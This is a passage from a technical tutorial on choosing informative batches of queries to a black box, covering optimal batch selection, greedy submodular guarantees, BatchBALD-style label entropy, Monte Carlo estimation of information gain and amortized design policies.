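Ko, Lee and Queyranne proved in 1995 that a closely related problem, maximum entropy sampling, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) gives a version in which the input is a covariance matrix for a set of Gaussian variables, and the question is whether any k of them have a joint entropy above a given value.

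Finding the best batch is as hard as maximum entropy sampling. The joint gain is ½ ln det(I + K/σ²), so choosing a batch means choosing rows, and the matching columns, of the matrix I + K/σ² for the whole pool. Any maximum entropy problem with an invertible covariance matrix can be put in this form. Dividing the covariance matrix by its smallest eigenvalue does not change which set is best, and it gives the identity plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, which can serve as K/σ². A quick method for finding the best batch would therefore solve maximum entropy sampling quickly too. Fampa and Lee (2025), in *Recent Advances in Maximum-Entropy Sampling*, report this equivalence under the name "data fusion", because the new queries add to information the investigator already has.

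The problem is easier when the candidates form a chain, with each one correlated only with its two neighbours. An exact method then needs at most on the order of n⁵ steps for n candidates, but altered texts or robot configurations will rarely form a chain. The problem stays NP-hard even when a single candidate is correlated with all the others and those others are uncorrelated with one another.

### How exact solvers work

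Exact solvers use branch and bound, which rules out many batches at once. The solver splits the batches into those that include a given candidate and those that don't, then splits each group again on another candidate. For each group, it computes an upper bound on the joint gain of any batch in it, and discards the group if that bound is below the gain of the best batch found so far.

One way to get a bound is to allow fractions of queries. Each candidate gets a share between 0 and 1, the shares add up to the batch size B, and with V = I the solver maximises

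½ ln det(I + sum of share × zzᵀ).

This function is concave in the shares, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Every real batch is an allowed assignment in which each share is 0 or 1, so its gain can't exceed that of the best fractional assignment.

For example, suppose we want the best batch of two from the candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). The best fractional batch gives them shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 and has a gain of 0.699 nats. The actual batch of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a gain of 0.693. Requiring (0.75, 0.75) to be in the batch lowers the best fractional gain to 0.685, below 0.693, so no batch containing that point can be the best. The search ends with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the best batch.

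Much of the research on these solvers is about tightening their bounds, since a tighter bound lets the solver discard more groups. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a constant changes the true answer by a known amount but can change some bounds by a different amount, so the solver can search for the constant that gives the tightest bound. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *From Majorization to Scaling*, extend this method and prove that their bound is at least as tight as earlier ones of the same kind. In their tests it was the tightest available on nearly every problem. Fampa and Lee describe how tight bounds also let the solver rule out individual candidates. If forcing a candidate into the batch would push the bound below the best gain found so far, the solver can remove that candidate for good.

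In *Finding Maximum Determinant Principal Submatrices via Hadamard Bounds and Projection Methods*, Hu, Sremac and colleagues (2025) use a bound that takes less computation. The determinant of a square matrix is at most the product of the lengths of its rows. Once the solver has chosen some rows, it subtracts from each remaining row the part that lies in the directions of the chosen rows. This shortens the remaining rows without changing the determinant, so the bound drops. They ran the solver on public datasets with a ten-minute limit on a desktop computer, choosing as many rows as the dataset had features.

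| Pool | Batch size | Possible batches | Time to prove the best batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,372 | 4 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 seconds |
| 683 | 9 | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 29 seconds |
| 1,484 | 8 | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 157 seconds |
| 1,014 | 6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 511 seconds |
| 60 | 12 | 1.4 × 10¹² | Not within 10 minutes |
| 9,568 | 4 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | Not within 10 minutes |
| 1,030 | 8 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | Not within 10 minutes |

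The number of possible batches is a poor guide to how long the solver will take. The solver failed on the pool of 60, although that pool has about 400 million times fewer possible batches than the pool of 1,484. The time depends on how fast the bounds fall as the solver commits to candidates, and that varies with the data. An investigator choosing a batch of 10 from 1,000 candidates could not tell in advance whether the search would take a minute or a week.

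These times are only a rough guide to the batch problem here, because Hu and colleagues' solver assumes no prior and no earlier queries, and its row-shortening step works only if the batch size equals the number of parameters. When the search ran out of time, they used the fractional bound to check the best batch it had found. For the pool of 60, the bound took 0.07 seconds to compute, but it showed only that this batch was within about 5 nats of the best possible.

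### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection has a worst-case guarantee because joint information gain is submodular. This means that a query never adds more to a larger batch than it would have added to a smaller batch contained in it. In the BALD form, the gain from adding a query to a batch is

H[y | answers of the batch] − E_φ( H[y | φ] ).

Enlarging the batch never raises the first term, because on average more information never makes an answer harder to predict. The second term does not depend on the batch if the answers are independent of one another once the parameters are known. Adding a query also never lowers the joint gain.

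Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed in 1978 that these two properties are enough. The argument takes four steps.

1. Suppose the greedy batch has some queries in it already. Adding all B queries of the best batch would bring its gain up to at least that of the best batch, because adding queries never lowers the gain.
2. By submodularity, those B queries together add no more than the sum of what each would add alone. At least one of them must therefore add 1/B of the remaining shortfall or more.
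3. Greedy selection takes the candidate that adds most, so its next pick also closes at least 1/B of the shortfall.
4. After B picks the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best gain.

Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/B)ᴮ of the best joint gain. This bound is 75% for a batch of two and 65% for a batch of ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, for large batches.

With the three candidates from before, greedy selection starts with (0.75, 0.75) and ends with a pair that gives 0.652 nats. That is 94% of the best pair's 0.693 nats, well above the guaranteed 75%.

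Exchanges can improve a greedy batch with little computation. Each exchange replaces a query in the batch with one outside it if that raises the joint gain. In the example, replacing (0.75, 0.75) with the unused candidate gives the best batch. For a batch of 10 from a pool of 1,000, trying every possible exchange once takes 9,900 scorings, about as many as the greedy selection. Ko, Lee and Queyranne used greedy selection and exchanges to find a good starting batch for their exact solver.

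### Where the guarantee applies

The noise level may differ between candidates, as in LIME-style surrogates, but the errors on different queries must be independent. If one operator scores a whole batch of robot trials too generously, the errors are correlated and the guarantee can fail.

The guarantee also applies only when the goal is to learn about everything the surrogate is uncertain about. Suppose that the surrogate has two weights and the investigator wants to learn only the first, φ₁. A query at (0, 1) measures the other weight and by itself gives no information about φ₁. After a query at (1, 1), which measures the sum of the weights, the query at (0, 1) adds 0.053 nats because it helps to separate the two. It therefore adds more information to a larger batch, which violates submodularity. Krause and colleagues give a similar example with three correlated Gaussian variables. For the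 same reason, the guarantee does not cover batches that target only a Gaussian process's hyperparameters.

It also does not cover the raw entropy of the answers, which is submodular but can fall as queries are added. Suppose a Gaussian process has k(z, z) = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, and we query the same input twice. Given the first answer, the second has a predictive variance of about 0.02 and an entropy of −0.54 nats. The second query therefore lowers the joint entropy of the answers, although it gives 0.34 nats of information about the function.

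The guarantee does extend to Bayesian D-optimal design, which for the linear surrogate is the same as maximising joint gain, although Krause and colleagues conclude from such cases that it does not. Their counterexample concerns the entropy of the answers. The gain subtracts the entropy of the noise from this, and the result never falls as queries are added. With constant noise, the two quantities differ by the same amount for every batch of a given size, so greedy selection picks the same queries under either. The 63% is a fraction of the gain, not of the entropy.

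If queries take different amounts of time, the natural change is to pick the candidate with the most gain per minute. This rule alone has no guarantee. With 100 minutes available, it would pick a one-minute query worth 0.01 nats over a 100-minute query worth 0.9 nats, leaving too little time for the second. Krause and colleagues restore the 63% guarantee by starting a separate greedy run from every possible set of up to three queries and keeping the best result. With 1,000 candidates that means about 166 million runs, so the method is practical only for small pools.

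### How close greedy selection comes

Submodularity also lets the investigator check how close a particular batch comes to the best one. Krause and colleagues show that the best gain is at most the gain of the current batch plus the B largest gains that single candidates would still add to it. When the current batch is empty, this limit is the sum of the B largest separate scores. In the example, the two largest are 0.377 and 0.347, so no pair can gain more than 0.724 nats. The greedy pair gains 0.652, so it must reach at least 90% of the best, even though the best pair is unknown. Greedy selection computes these scores anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation. The sum is a valid upper limit because it counts overlap twice, which also makes it a poor rule for choosing a batch.

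Greedy selection has come close to the best batch in tests. Krause and colleagues chose up to five temperature sensor positions out of 16, a problem small enough to solve exactly, and greedy selection always came within 5% of the best. They maximised information about the temperature at the unmeasured positions rather than about the parameters, but greedy selection has almost the same guarantee for that objective.

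In *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection*, Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026) compared methods by the joint gain itself. For 30 measurement points chosen from 6,001 along a simulated film of liquid, they compared greedy selection with methods that find the main patterns of variation in the covariance matrix and pick points that distinguish those patterns. In units of ln det, without the factor of ½, greedy selection scored 218.58 and the best of the other methods scored 221.39. The difference is 1.3%, or 1.4 nats of information, about as much as two yes-or-no answers at even odds would give. Every method beat all 10,000 random batches. On a map of sea surface temperature with 44,219 candidate points and 250 sensors, greedy selection and three alternatives all scored between 1,067 and 1,077.

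Neither comparison includes a batch proven to maximize the joint gain, so greedy selection could be further from the optimum than these figures suggest. But the methods work very differently and their results agree to within about 1%, so a much better batch seems unlikely.

### What greedy selection costs

When the surrogate is linear with d parameters and there are A candidates, the investigator does not have to compute a determinant for every candidate at every pick.

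1. Compute the score zᵀVz for every candidate. Each takes about d² multiplications, so the pool takes about A d².
2. Pick the candidate z* with the largest score, s*, and compute u = Vz*. This takes about d².
3. Subtract (zᵀu)²/(1 + s*) from the score of every other candidate. This takes about d per candidate, or A d in all.
4. Subtract uuᵀ/(1 + s*) from V, which takes about d² again, and return to step 2.

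In the earlier example with a = (1, 0), b = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (0, 0.8), picking a gives s* = 1 and u = (1, 0). Step 3 then lowers the score of b to 0.82 − 0.9²/2 = 0.415, which matches the result of recomputing V.

The first scoring takes about A d² steps, and each pick takes about A d + d² more. The counts below are for 1,000 candidates, 20 parameters and a batch of 10.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
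| Top-10 selection | 400,000 |
| Greedy selection with updates | 604,000 |
| Greedy selection, scoring from scratch at each pick | 4,000,000 |

Accounting for overlap takes about 50% more computation than ignoring it, and either takes around a millisecond on a laptop. Chugh and colleagues could therefore replace their top-10 selection with greedy selection with almost no increase in running time. The weights π(z) don't change the procedure, since the investigator can multiply each candidate's features by √π(z) at the start.

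### The Gaussian process version

A Gaussian process has no finite list of weights, so the calculation uses covariances between candidates. With A candidates and a batch of size B, computing a fresh determinant to score each candidate takes on the order of AB⁴ steps. Chen and colleagues reduce this to the order of AB² with an incremental Cholesky factorisation, which they take from work on recommending varied items to users.

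The Cholesky factorisation writes a covariance matrix as a triangular matrix times its transpose. The algorithm builds the triangular matrix one row at a time. For each candidate, it stores one number per pick so far and a remaining variance, which starts at 1 + k(z, z)/σ². After each pick, it updates these values for every other candidate as follows.

1. It takes the candidate's covariance with the new pick, divided by σ², and subtracts the part that earlier picks already explain. That part is the sum of products of the two stored lists.
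2. It divides the result by the square root of the new pick's remaining variance and adds it to the candidate's list.
3. It subtracts the square of this new number from the candidate's remaining variance.

The gain from adding a candidate is half the logarithm of its remaining variance. With k(z, z) = 1 and σ² = 0.25, every candidate starts with a remaining variance of 1 + 1/0.25 = 5. After one pick, a candidate half a length scale away has a covariance of 0.88/0.25 = 3.53 with it. Dividing this by √5 gives 1.58, and subtracting the square of that from 5 leaves a variance of 2.51. The gain is ½ ln 2.51 = 0.46 nats, the same as before.

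For the liquid film, with 6,001 candidates and 30 picks, the saving is a factor of about 900. The algorithm also needs only the picks' columns of the covariance matrix, not the full matrix, which would have almost two billion entries for the ocean map.

The algorithm treats queries from earlier rounds as picks it has already made. When there are several hundred, processing them can take more computation than choosing the new batch. If the hyperparameters stay fixed, an investigator can store the lists from round to round, but re-estimating the length scale changes every covariance, so the algorithm has to recompute the lists from scratch.

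### Lazy evaluation

Submodularity can also reduce the number of scores to compute, which helps when each one is slow. A candidate's gain never rises as the batch grows, so its score from an earlier pick is an upper limit on its current score. The investigator sorts the candidates by their latest scores and rescores only the top one. If it stays on top, it is the next pick, and the rest don't need rescoring. If it drops, the investigator moves it down the list and rescores the new top candidate.

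The separate gains from a, b and c are 0.347, 0.299 and 0.247 nats. After adding a to the batch, the investigator rescores b, which falls to 0.174, and then c, which stays at 0.247 and is chosen next. Any further candidates with old scores below 0.247 would not need rescoring. In the experiments of Krause and colleagues, this method cut the number of scorings by a factor of six and gave the same result as full greedy selection.

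Lazy evaluation helps less with the linear surrogate, where updating a candidate's score takes only d steps. It also relies on each candidate's gain shrinking as the batch grows. That may not happen when the target is the hyperparameters alone, so lazy evaluation can then miss the candidate with the largest gain.

Another option is to score only a random sample of the pool at each pick. With 1,000 candidates and a batch of 10, drawing a fresh sample of 230 for each pick takes 2,300 scorings instead of 9,955. The guarantee weakens from 63% to 53% and holds only on average over the random samples.

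### Batches of class labels

For a classifier the joint gain has no determinant formula. BatchBALD, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, computes it as

H[y₁, …, y_B] − sum over the batch of E_φ( H[yᵢ | φ] ).

The second term is easy to compute because the labels are independent once the parameters are known, so it is a sum of one average per query. The first term is the entropy of the whole set of labels, and computing it requires the probability of every combination of labels. With C classes and a batch of B queries, there are Cᴮ combinations.

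Deleting "Host" from two posts can have four combinations of outcomes. In the earlier example, the probability is 0.09 that both labels change, 0.09 that only the first changes, 0.09 that only the second changes, and 0.73 that neither changes. The entropy of this distribution is 0.880 nats, and subtracting 0.325 for each post leaves a gain of 0.230. Ten posts would have 1,024 combinations, and ten images with ten possible labels each would have ten billion.

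Kirsch and colleagues make this manageable in two ways. They draw parameter settings from the posterior and store, for each setting, the probability of every combination of labels for the queries already in the batch. Testing a new candidate then takes one matrix multiplication, which extends every stored combination by each of the candidate's possible labels. When there are too many combinations, they use a random sample of them but still go through all of the new candidate's labels. In their experiments, they switched to sampling after about four picks and used 10,000 samples.

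The 2019 BatchBALD results still show the benefit of the extra computation. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes, top-5 selection by BALD score did no better than random choice, and BatchBALD beat both. On CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small photographs, reaching 59% accuracy took 1,170 labels with BatchBALD and 1,330 with top-10 selection. On the MNIST digits, batches of 40 did only slightly worse than batches of 10, possibly because of noise in the sampled entropies. With retraining time included, BatchBALD with batches of 10 was much faster than labelling one image at a time and only slightly slower than top-10 selection.

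Two methods from 2023 avoid long combinations. 2-BALD, the simplest member of the k-BALD family, adds up the separate scores and subtracts the overlap of every pair of queries. Larger values of k add corrections for groups of three or more. Large BatchBALD also corrects the separate scores using pairs. A pair has only C² combinations, and each pick requires only one new overlap per candidate, with the latest query in the batch.

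The word-deletion example shows how good the approximation is. Each test of "Host" has a gain of 0.146 nats, and each pair of tests overlaps by 0.063.

| Tests of "Host" | Sum of separate gains (nats) | Pairwise approximation (nats) | Joint gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.439 | 0.250 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 1.463 | −1.368 | At most 0.325 |

The approximation is exact for two queries and close for three. For ten, the 45 pairs subtract the same overlap repeatedly, so the approximation is negative, which is impossible for a true gain. This is mostly harmless in greedy selection, since the rule just avoids near-copies. But the rule could reject a query that overlaps a little with many others and would still add information.

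*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) introduces BBB-AL, which scores a batch using the class probabilities that the surrogate predicts instead of the labels. These probabilities vary only because the parameters are uncertain. BBB-AL treats them as Gaussian and as independent between classes, so the score is a sum of C log-determinants of B × B covariance matrices, one for each class. The incremental Cholesky algorithm applies directly.

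The table compares approximate numbers of steps for 1,000 candidates, a batch of 10, ten classes and 100 parameter draws, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Top-10 selection by BALD score | 10⁶ |
| BBB-AL | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 2-BALD | 10⁸ |
| BatchBALD with 10,000 sampled combinations | 10¹¹ |
| BatchBALD with every combination | 10¹⁵ |

Ober and colleagues tested BBB-AL against BatchBALD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with batches of 1, 10 and 50. BBB-AL was much faster for the larger batches and reached better accuracy. It was slightly ahead even with batches of one image, which cannot contain overlap.

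They also show BatchBALD picking the same input twice in a small example, which they attribute to its failure to separate noise from model uncertainty. Whether the repeat is a mistake depends on the black box. If the labels are random, as when a robot succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, repeating a trial can be the most informative choice. If the black box always gives the same answer to the same input, a repeat adds no information, even if it scores highly under a surrogate that treats its own mismatch with the black box as noise. BBB-AL never repeats an input, because two identical rows make the determinant zero. Its score is a raw entropy, though, so the 63% guarantee does not apply.

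## What if information gain has no closed formula?

The determinant formulas require a surrogate whose predictions are Gaussian. Suppose the investigator models the robot's score with a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. Each setting of the network's weights may still predict a Gaussian answer, but averaging these predictions over all plausible settings gives a mixture that can have almost any shape. The entropy of such a mixture has no general formula.

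The mutual-information form of the gain, written as a single average, is

EIG(z) = E_{φ,y}[ ln p(y | z, φ) − ln p(y | z) ],  with p(y | z) = E_φ[ p(y | z, φ) ].

The term ln p(y | z, φ) is easy to compute, because the surrogate's parameters φ determine the density of an answer. The term ln p(y | z) is harder, because it is the logarithm of an average over all parameter settings, and the outer average requires it for every possible answer. Even for the surrogate with two possible curves, the information gain has no closed formula, and the value of 0.34 nats for curves 2σ apart comes from numerical integration. This integration is quick with two curves but much harder with a network, which can have thousands of weights.

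### Nested Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples. The gain contains one average inside another, so the standard method puts one round of sampling inside another. For one candidate z, it works as follows.

1. Draw a parameter setting φ from the posterior, and simulate an answer y by running the surrogate at z with that setting and adding noise.
2. Compute p(y | z, φ), the density of that answer under the setting that produced it.
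3. Draw M fresh settings from the posterior, compute the density of the same y under each, and average the M densities. This estimates p(y | z).
4. Subtract the logarithm of the average in step 3 from the logarithm of the density in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 N times and average the results.

The N settings from step 1 are the outer samples and the settings from step 3 are the inner samples. The surrogate runs N(M + 1) times for each candidate.

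The density estimate in step 3 is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose the true density is 0.2 and step 3 gives 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The logarithms average −1.75, whereas ln 0.2 is −1.61, so the estimated gain is too high by 0.14 nats. Taking more outer samples does not reduce this bias, because every sample has the same expected error. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that the bias arises because applying a nonlinear function to an unbiased estimate generally makes it biased. According to *Optimal experimental design*, the bias shrinks as 1/M and the variance mainly as 1/N.

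The linear surrogate's gain has an exact formula, so we can use it to check the estimate. If r = zᵀVz, an estimate with N outer samples and M inner samples has a bias of about r/(2M) and a variance of about r/((1 + r)N). For the candidate a = (1, 0) with V = I, r is 1 and the exact gain is 0.347 nats. Suppose we want a typical error of 0.01 nats, which is enough to separate a from b = (0.9, 0.1), whose gain is 0.047 nats lower. The combination with the fewest runs is about 7,500 outer samples with 87 inner samples each, or 660,000 runs of the surrogate. If p(y | z) had a formula, 5,000 samples would be enough. Estimating the gain for 1,000 similar candidates would take about 660 million runs.

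The most efficient choice is to increase M in proportion to the square root of N. The typical error then falls as T^(−1/3), where T is the total number of runs, compared with T^(−1/2) for an ordinary average. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many runs instead of four. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives this rate when the outer function is smooth, and a slower guaranteed rate, T^(−1/4), when it is not.

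The bias also differs between candidates, so it can change their ranking. *Optimal experimental design* gives an example with a linear surrogate in which only some parameters were of interest. The bias was largest where the answers were most informative, and it hid the location of the best design. For a batch with joint gain g, r becomes e^(2g) − 1, so a batch with a gain of 3 nats needs roughly 20,000 inner samples per outer sample to reduce the bias to 0.01.

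Two refinements reduce the computation needed. Drawing the inner samples from an approximate posterior given the simulated answer lowers both bias and variance, but the error still falls at the same rate. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many estimates that use few inner samples with a few that use many, restores the ordinary Monte Carlo rate.

### Comparing a few posterior draws

Nested Monte Carlo draws new inner samples for every simulated answer. It is much cheaper to draw one small set of parameter settings and use it throughout. With a neural network, the draws usually come from an ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starts, or from dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. Both only approximate the posterior. If the answer is a class label, the estimate from M draws is

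H[ average of the M predicted distributions ] − average of their M entropies.

This is the BALD formula with M draws in place of the whole posterior. It takes M runs of the network per candidate, plus simple arithmetic.

With few draws, the estimate is too low on average. In the word-deletion example, the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the classifier depends on "Host". All five draws miss this case 59% of the time, and then every test of "Host" scores zero. The five-draw estimate averages 0.110 nats, while the exact gain is 0.146. With 50 draws, the average is 0.142, and all the draws miss the case only 0.5% of the time.

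*BALD and BED* proves that the expected value of this estimate equals a known lower bound on the true gain, called prior contrastive estimation. That bound changes step 3 of nested Monte Carlo by including the setting that produced y among the M settings. This tends to make the average density too high, and so the estimated gain too low.

It also caps the estimate. The average in step 3 is now at least 1/M times the density in step 2, so the density is at most M times the average and the estimated gain can't exceed ln M. With five draws, the cap is 1.61 nats. This doesn't matter for one yes-or-no answer, which can't give more than 0.69 nats anyway, but it matters for precise numerical answers. A candidate whose model variance is 100 times the noise variance has a gain of 2.31 nats, and an estimate that high requires at least 11 draws. If the noise is very small and there are only five draws,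 every candidate on which all five disagree scores about 1.61, so the estimate can't rank them.

If the average leaves out the setting that produced y, the estimate is too high on average instead. *BALD and BED* recommends computing both estimates from the same draws and using more draws if they are far apart. If one of five draws has the classifier depending on "Host", the two estimates are 0.25 and 0.44 nats, so five draws are too few. But if none of the five does, both estimates are zero and the check doesn't detect the problem.

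### Estimating only the entropy of the answer

When the answer is a number with Gaussian noise, M draws give M bell curves, and the entropy of their mixture also has no closed formula. Chen and colleagues estimate it without running the surrogate again, for cases where the entropy of the noise is known.

1. Draw M parameter settings, run the surrogate once with each, and store the predictions.
2. Form an equal mixture of M Gaussians centred on the stored predictions, each with the variance of the noise.
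3. Pick one stored prediction at random, add noise to get an answer, and compute minus the logarithm of the mixture's density there. Average this over N answers.

Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives the gain. For candidate a, 2,500 stored predictions and 10,000 simulated answers give a typical error of 0.01 nats. That takes 2,500 runs of the surrogate instead of 660,000. Step 3 also needs 25 million evaluations of a Gaussian density, but these are simple arithmetic.

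The noise can differ between candidates, as it does in LIME-style surrogates, as long as it doesn't depend on the parameters. The investigator then subtracts each candidate's own noise entropy. The ln M ceiling still applies.

Chen and colleagues also show that spreading the M settings evenly through the parameter space, a technique called quasi-Monte Carlo, makes the error fall almost as fast as 1/M. The table, based on their comparison of published rates, gives the increase in surrogate runs needed to make the error ten times smaller.

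| Method | Increase in surrogate runs |
|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | 1,000 times |
| Learned approximation of the inner average | 100 times |
| Entropy only, random settings | 100 times |
| Entropy only, evenly spread settings | About 10 times |

These figures leave out the arithmetic in step 3. Chen and colleagues found the predicted rates in two tests, with 20 and 100 unknown parameters. They warn that the advantage of even spacing can depend on the number of parameters, so it may not carry over to a network with thousands of weights. Ensembles and dropout also provide no simple way to space the draws evenly.

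### Learning the inner average

Nested Monte Carlo estimates p(y | z) from scratch for each simulated answer, although similar answers usually have similar densities. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) proposes several methods that instead fit a function to simulated answers and use it for all of them.

- A function q(y) that approximates p(y | z) gives an upper bound on the gain.
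- A function q(φ | y) that approximates the posterior after the answer y gives a lower bound.
- A learned posterior can also supply the inner samples for nested Monte Carlo, which removes the remaining bias as M grows.

Each bound is off by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the learned one (for the posterior, averaged over answers). The error falls as T^(−1/2) if the chosen family of functions contains the true distribution; otherwise, some bias remains however long the fitting runs. Foster and colleagues suggest approximating the distribution of whichever has fewer dimensions, the answer or the parameters. A black-box query often returns a single number, so q(y) is usually easier to learn.

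In a spectroscopy example from *Optimal experimental design*, nested Monte Carlo used 1.58 million samples for a single design, and its estimate still appeared too high. The learned bounds used 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples and approached the true gain from above and below.

Some surrogates can simulate answers but can't compute their densities. The learned posterior still works for these, and so does InfoNCE, a contrastive bound computed by training a network to score how well an answer matches a parameter setting. The InfoNCE estimate also can't exceed ln M. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the same limit, set by the training batch size. Drawing the comparison samples from a learned posterior, and correcting for the change, removes the limit.

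### Ranking by the variance of the predictions

The cheapest alternative is to run the M networks on each candidate and rank the candidates by the variance of their predictions. This is closely related to the learned upper bound. If q(y) must be Gaussian, the best choice has the same mean and variance as the answers, and with Gaussian noise the bound becomes

½ ln(1 + model variance / noise variance).

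When the noise is constant, ranking by variance is therefore the same as ranking by this bound. The bound is exact if the predictions themselves follow a Gaussian distribution, but it can be far too high if they don't, as the table shows.

| Predictions across the posterior | Model variance | Gaussian bound (nats) | Exact gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4σ² | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Two equal groups 10σ apart | 25σ² | 1.629 | 0.693 |
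| 90% together, 10% of them 10σ away | 9σ² | 1.151 | 0.325 |

The variance rule ranks the Gaussian candidate last, although it has the largest gain. In the other two cases, as in the two-curve example, the answer can only show which group is right. A single badly trained network in an ensemble of ten produces the pattern in the last row, so the variance rule can keep choosing queries where one network is an outlier.

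Variance is a reasonable substitute for information gain when the noise is constant and the networks' predictions form one roughly bell-shaped cluster. It also works when the disagreement is small compared with the noise, because the gain is then about half the ratio of model variance to noise variance, whatever the shape of the predictions' distribution. If the noise differs between candidates, the investigator can divide each candidate's model variance by its noise variance. For yes-or-no answers, a similar approximation is the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. For settings that predict 0% and 20%, the approximation gives 0.056 nats and the exact gain is 0.075. For 40% and 60%, both are 0.020.

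A small ensemble also estimates variance poorly. For Gaussian predictions, the typical error is about 70% with five networks and 20% with 50. But variance has no ln M ceiling, so it can rank candidates better than the ensemble estimate of the gain when the noise is very small and the ensemble has few members.

### Training a network to propose the queries

Every method so far scores the pool again in each round. A learned policy, like the network in Deep Adaptive Design, does most of its computation beforehand, on simulated experiments.

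Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained one network both to choose queries and to estimate the parameters. The reward for a query is the increase in the log-probability that the network assigns to the true parameters, which are known during simulation. They compared the network with other methods at locating hidden signal sources.

| Method | Lower bound on total gain (nats) | Training time (hours) | Time in use (seconds) |
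|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 5.17 | None | Not reported |
| Optimising a contrastive bound for each query | 5.25 | None | 147 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 7.33 | 7.2 | 0.0001 |
| RL-BOED (a policy trained by reinforcement learning) | 7.70 | 63.3 | 0.0003 |
| ALINE | 8.91 | 21.2 | 0.03 |

Training ALINE takes as long as running about 520 experiments with the method that needs no training, which takes 147 seconds per experiment. On a second task, with six-dimensional queries, that method took 789 seconds per experiment, and training ALINE saved time overall after about 60 experiments. Someone studying a single black box would save no computing time, but the policies also gained more information because they plan for the whole sequence. The lower bounds in the table are contrastive, so the ln M ceiling applies to them too, and reporting 8.91 nats takes at least 7,400 samples.

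Training takes more compute as the problem grows. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) reports about 7 GPU-hours of training for a problem of size 10 and 40 GPU-hours for size 30, with each query then taking less than a second.

The main risk with a black box is that it differs from the simulations used for training. Huang and colleagues trained ALINE on functions drawn from Gaussian processes and compared its prediction error with that of ordinary Gaussian processes, including one that queried wherever its variance was highest. ALINE did about as well as the best of them on functions like those in training, and it had lower error than they did on three of four benchmark functions unlike the training functions. But it needs retraining whenever the prior or the number of input features changes, and its performance can drop when the answers differ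 greatly from the training data.

Several newer methods let a policy adapt after training. *Step-DAD* (2025) updates the policy periodically during the experiment, which adds computation between queries. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) handles limits that were not part of the policy's training, such as a rule that each query must be close to the previous one. An evaluator might want this rule to avoid large changes of table height between robot trials. The method uses the trained policy to suggest queries, then searches several steps ahead among the allowed ones. It gained more information than the policy alone for a modest amount of extra computation.

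*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that accepts a new prior, or data from earlier experiments, without retraining. A filter compares this information with the answers so far and discards whatever conflicts with them. On four benchmarks, reliable information sped up learning in the early queries, while with misleading information the policy performed nearly the same as it would have with none.

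## Is learning the surrogate's parameters the right goal?

An investigator rarely needs to know everything about a black box. Someone testing a robot policy for use in kitchens needs accurate predictions at the table heights found in kitchens, but the surrogate may be most uncertain at a height that no kitchen uses. Expected information gain and predictive variance would both favour that height, because neither depends on where the investigator needs accurate predictions.

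*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. The surrogate is a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and noise variance 1, and the investigator only needs predictions for inputs between 0 and 1. Ten queries at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 each gain ½ ln 2 nats, for a total of 3.47. But the covariance between the nearest query and the nearest input of interest is e⁻⁸¹, so the predictions of interest barely change. With M queries spaced M apart, the total gain grows without limit as M grows, while the information about any prediction of interest tends to zero.

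The problem is smaller for the linear surrogate, because a few weights determine all of its predictions, so learning those weights usually improves every prediction. It is worse for Gaussian processes and large neural networks, where much of the information from a query may be irrelevant to the inputs of interest.

The problem can also arise when the candidate pool comes from the same distribution as the inputs of interest. Bickford Smith and colleagues used BALD to choose up to 50 inputs to label for a two-class problem with two input dimensions. Larger pools contain more unusual inputs. BALD tended to select the most extreme ones, and accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random selection.

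### MacKay's other criteria

In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay derived three criteria, for learning the surrogate's parameters, learning the function's values in a region of interest, and determining which of two models is right. The first criterion is the total information gain.

For the region of interest, let r be a target input, meaning an input where the investigator needs a prediction. Let v(z) be the model variance at a candidate z, and c the covariance between f(z) and f(r). The answer at z and the value f(r) are both Gaussian, so the information that one gives about the other depends only on their correlation. As *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020) also states, it is

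−½ ln( 1 − c² / (v(r)(v(z) + σ²)) ).

MacKay's mean marginal information gain is the average of this quantity over a fixed set of targets.

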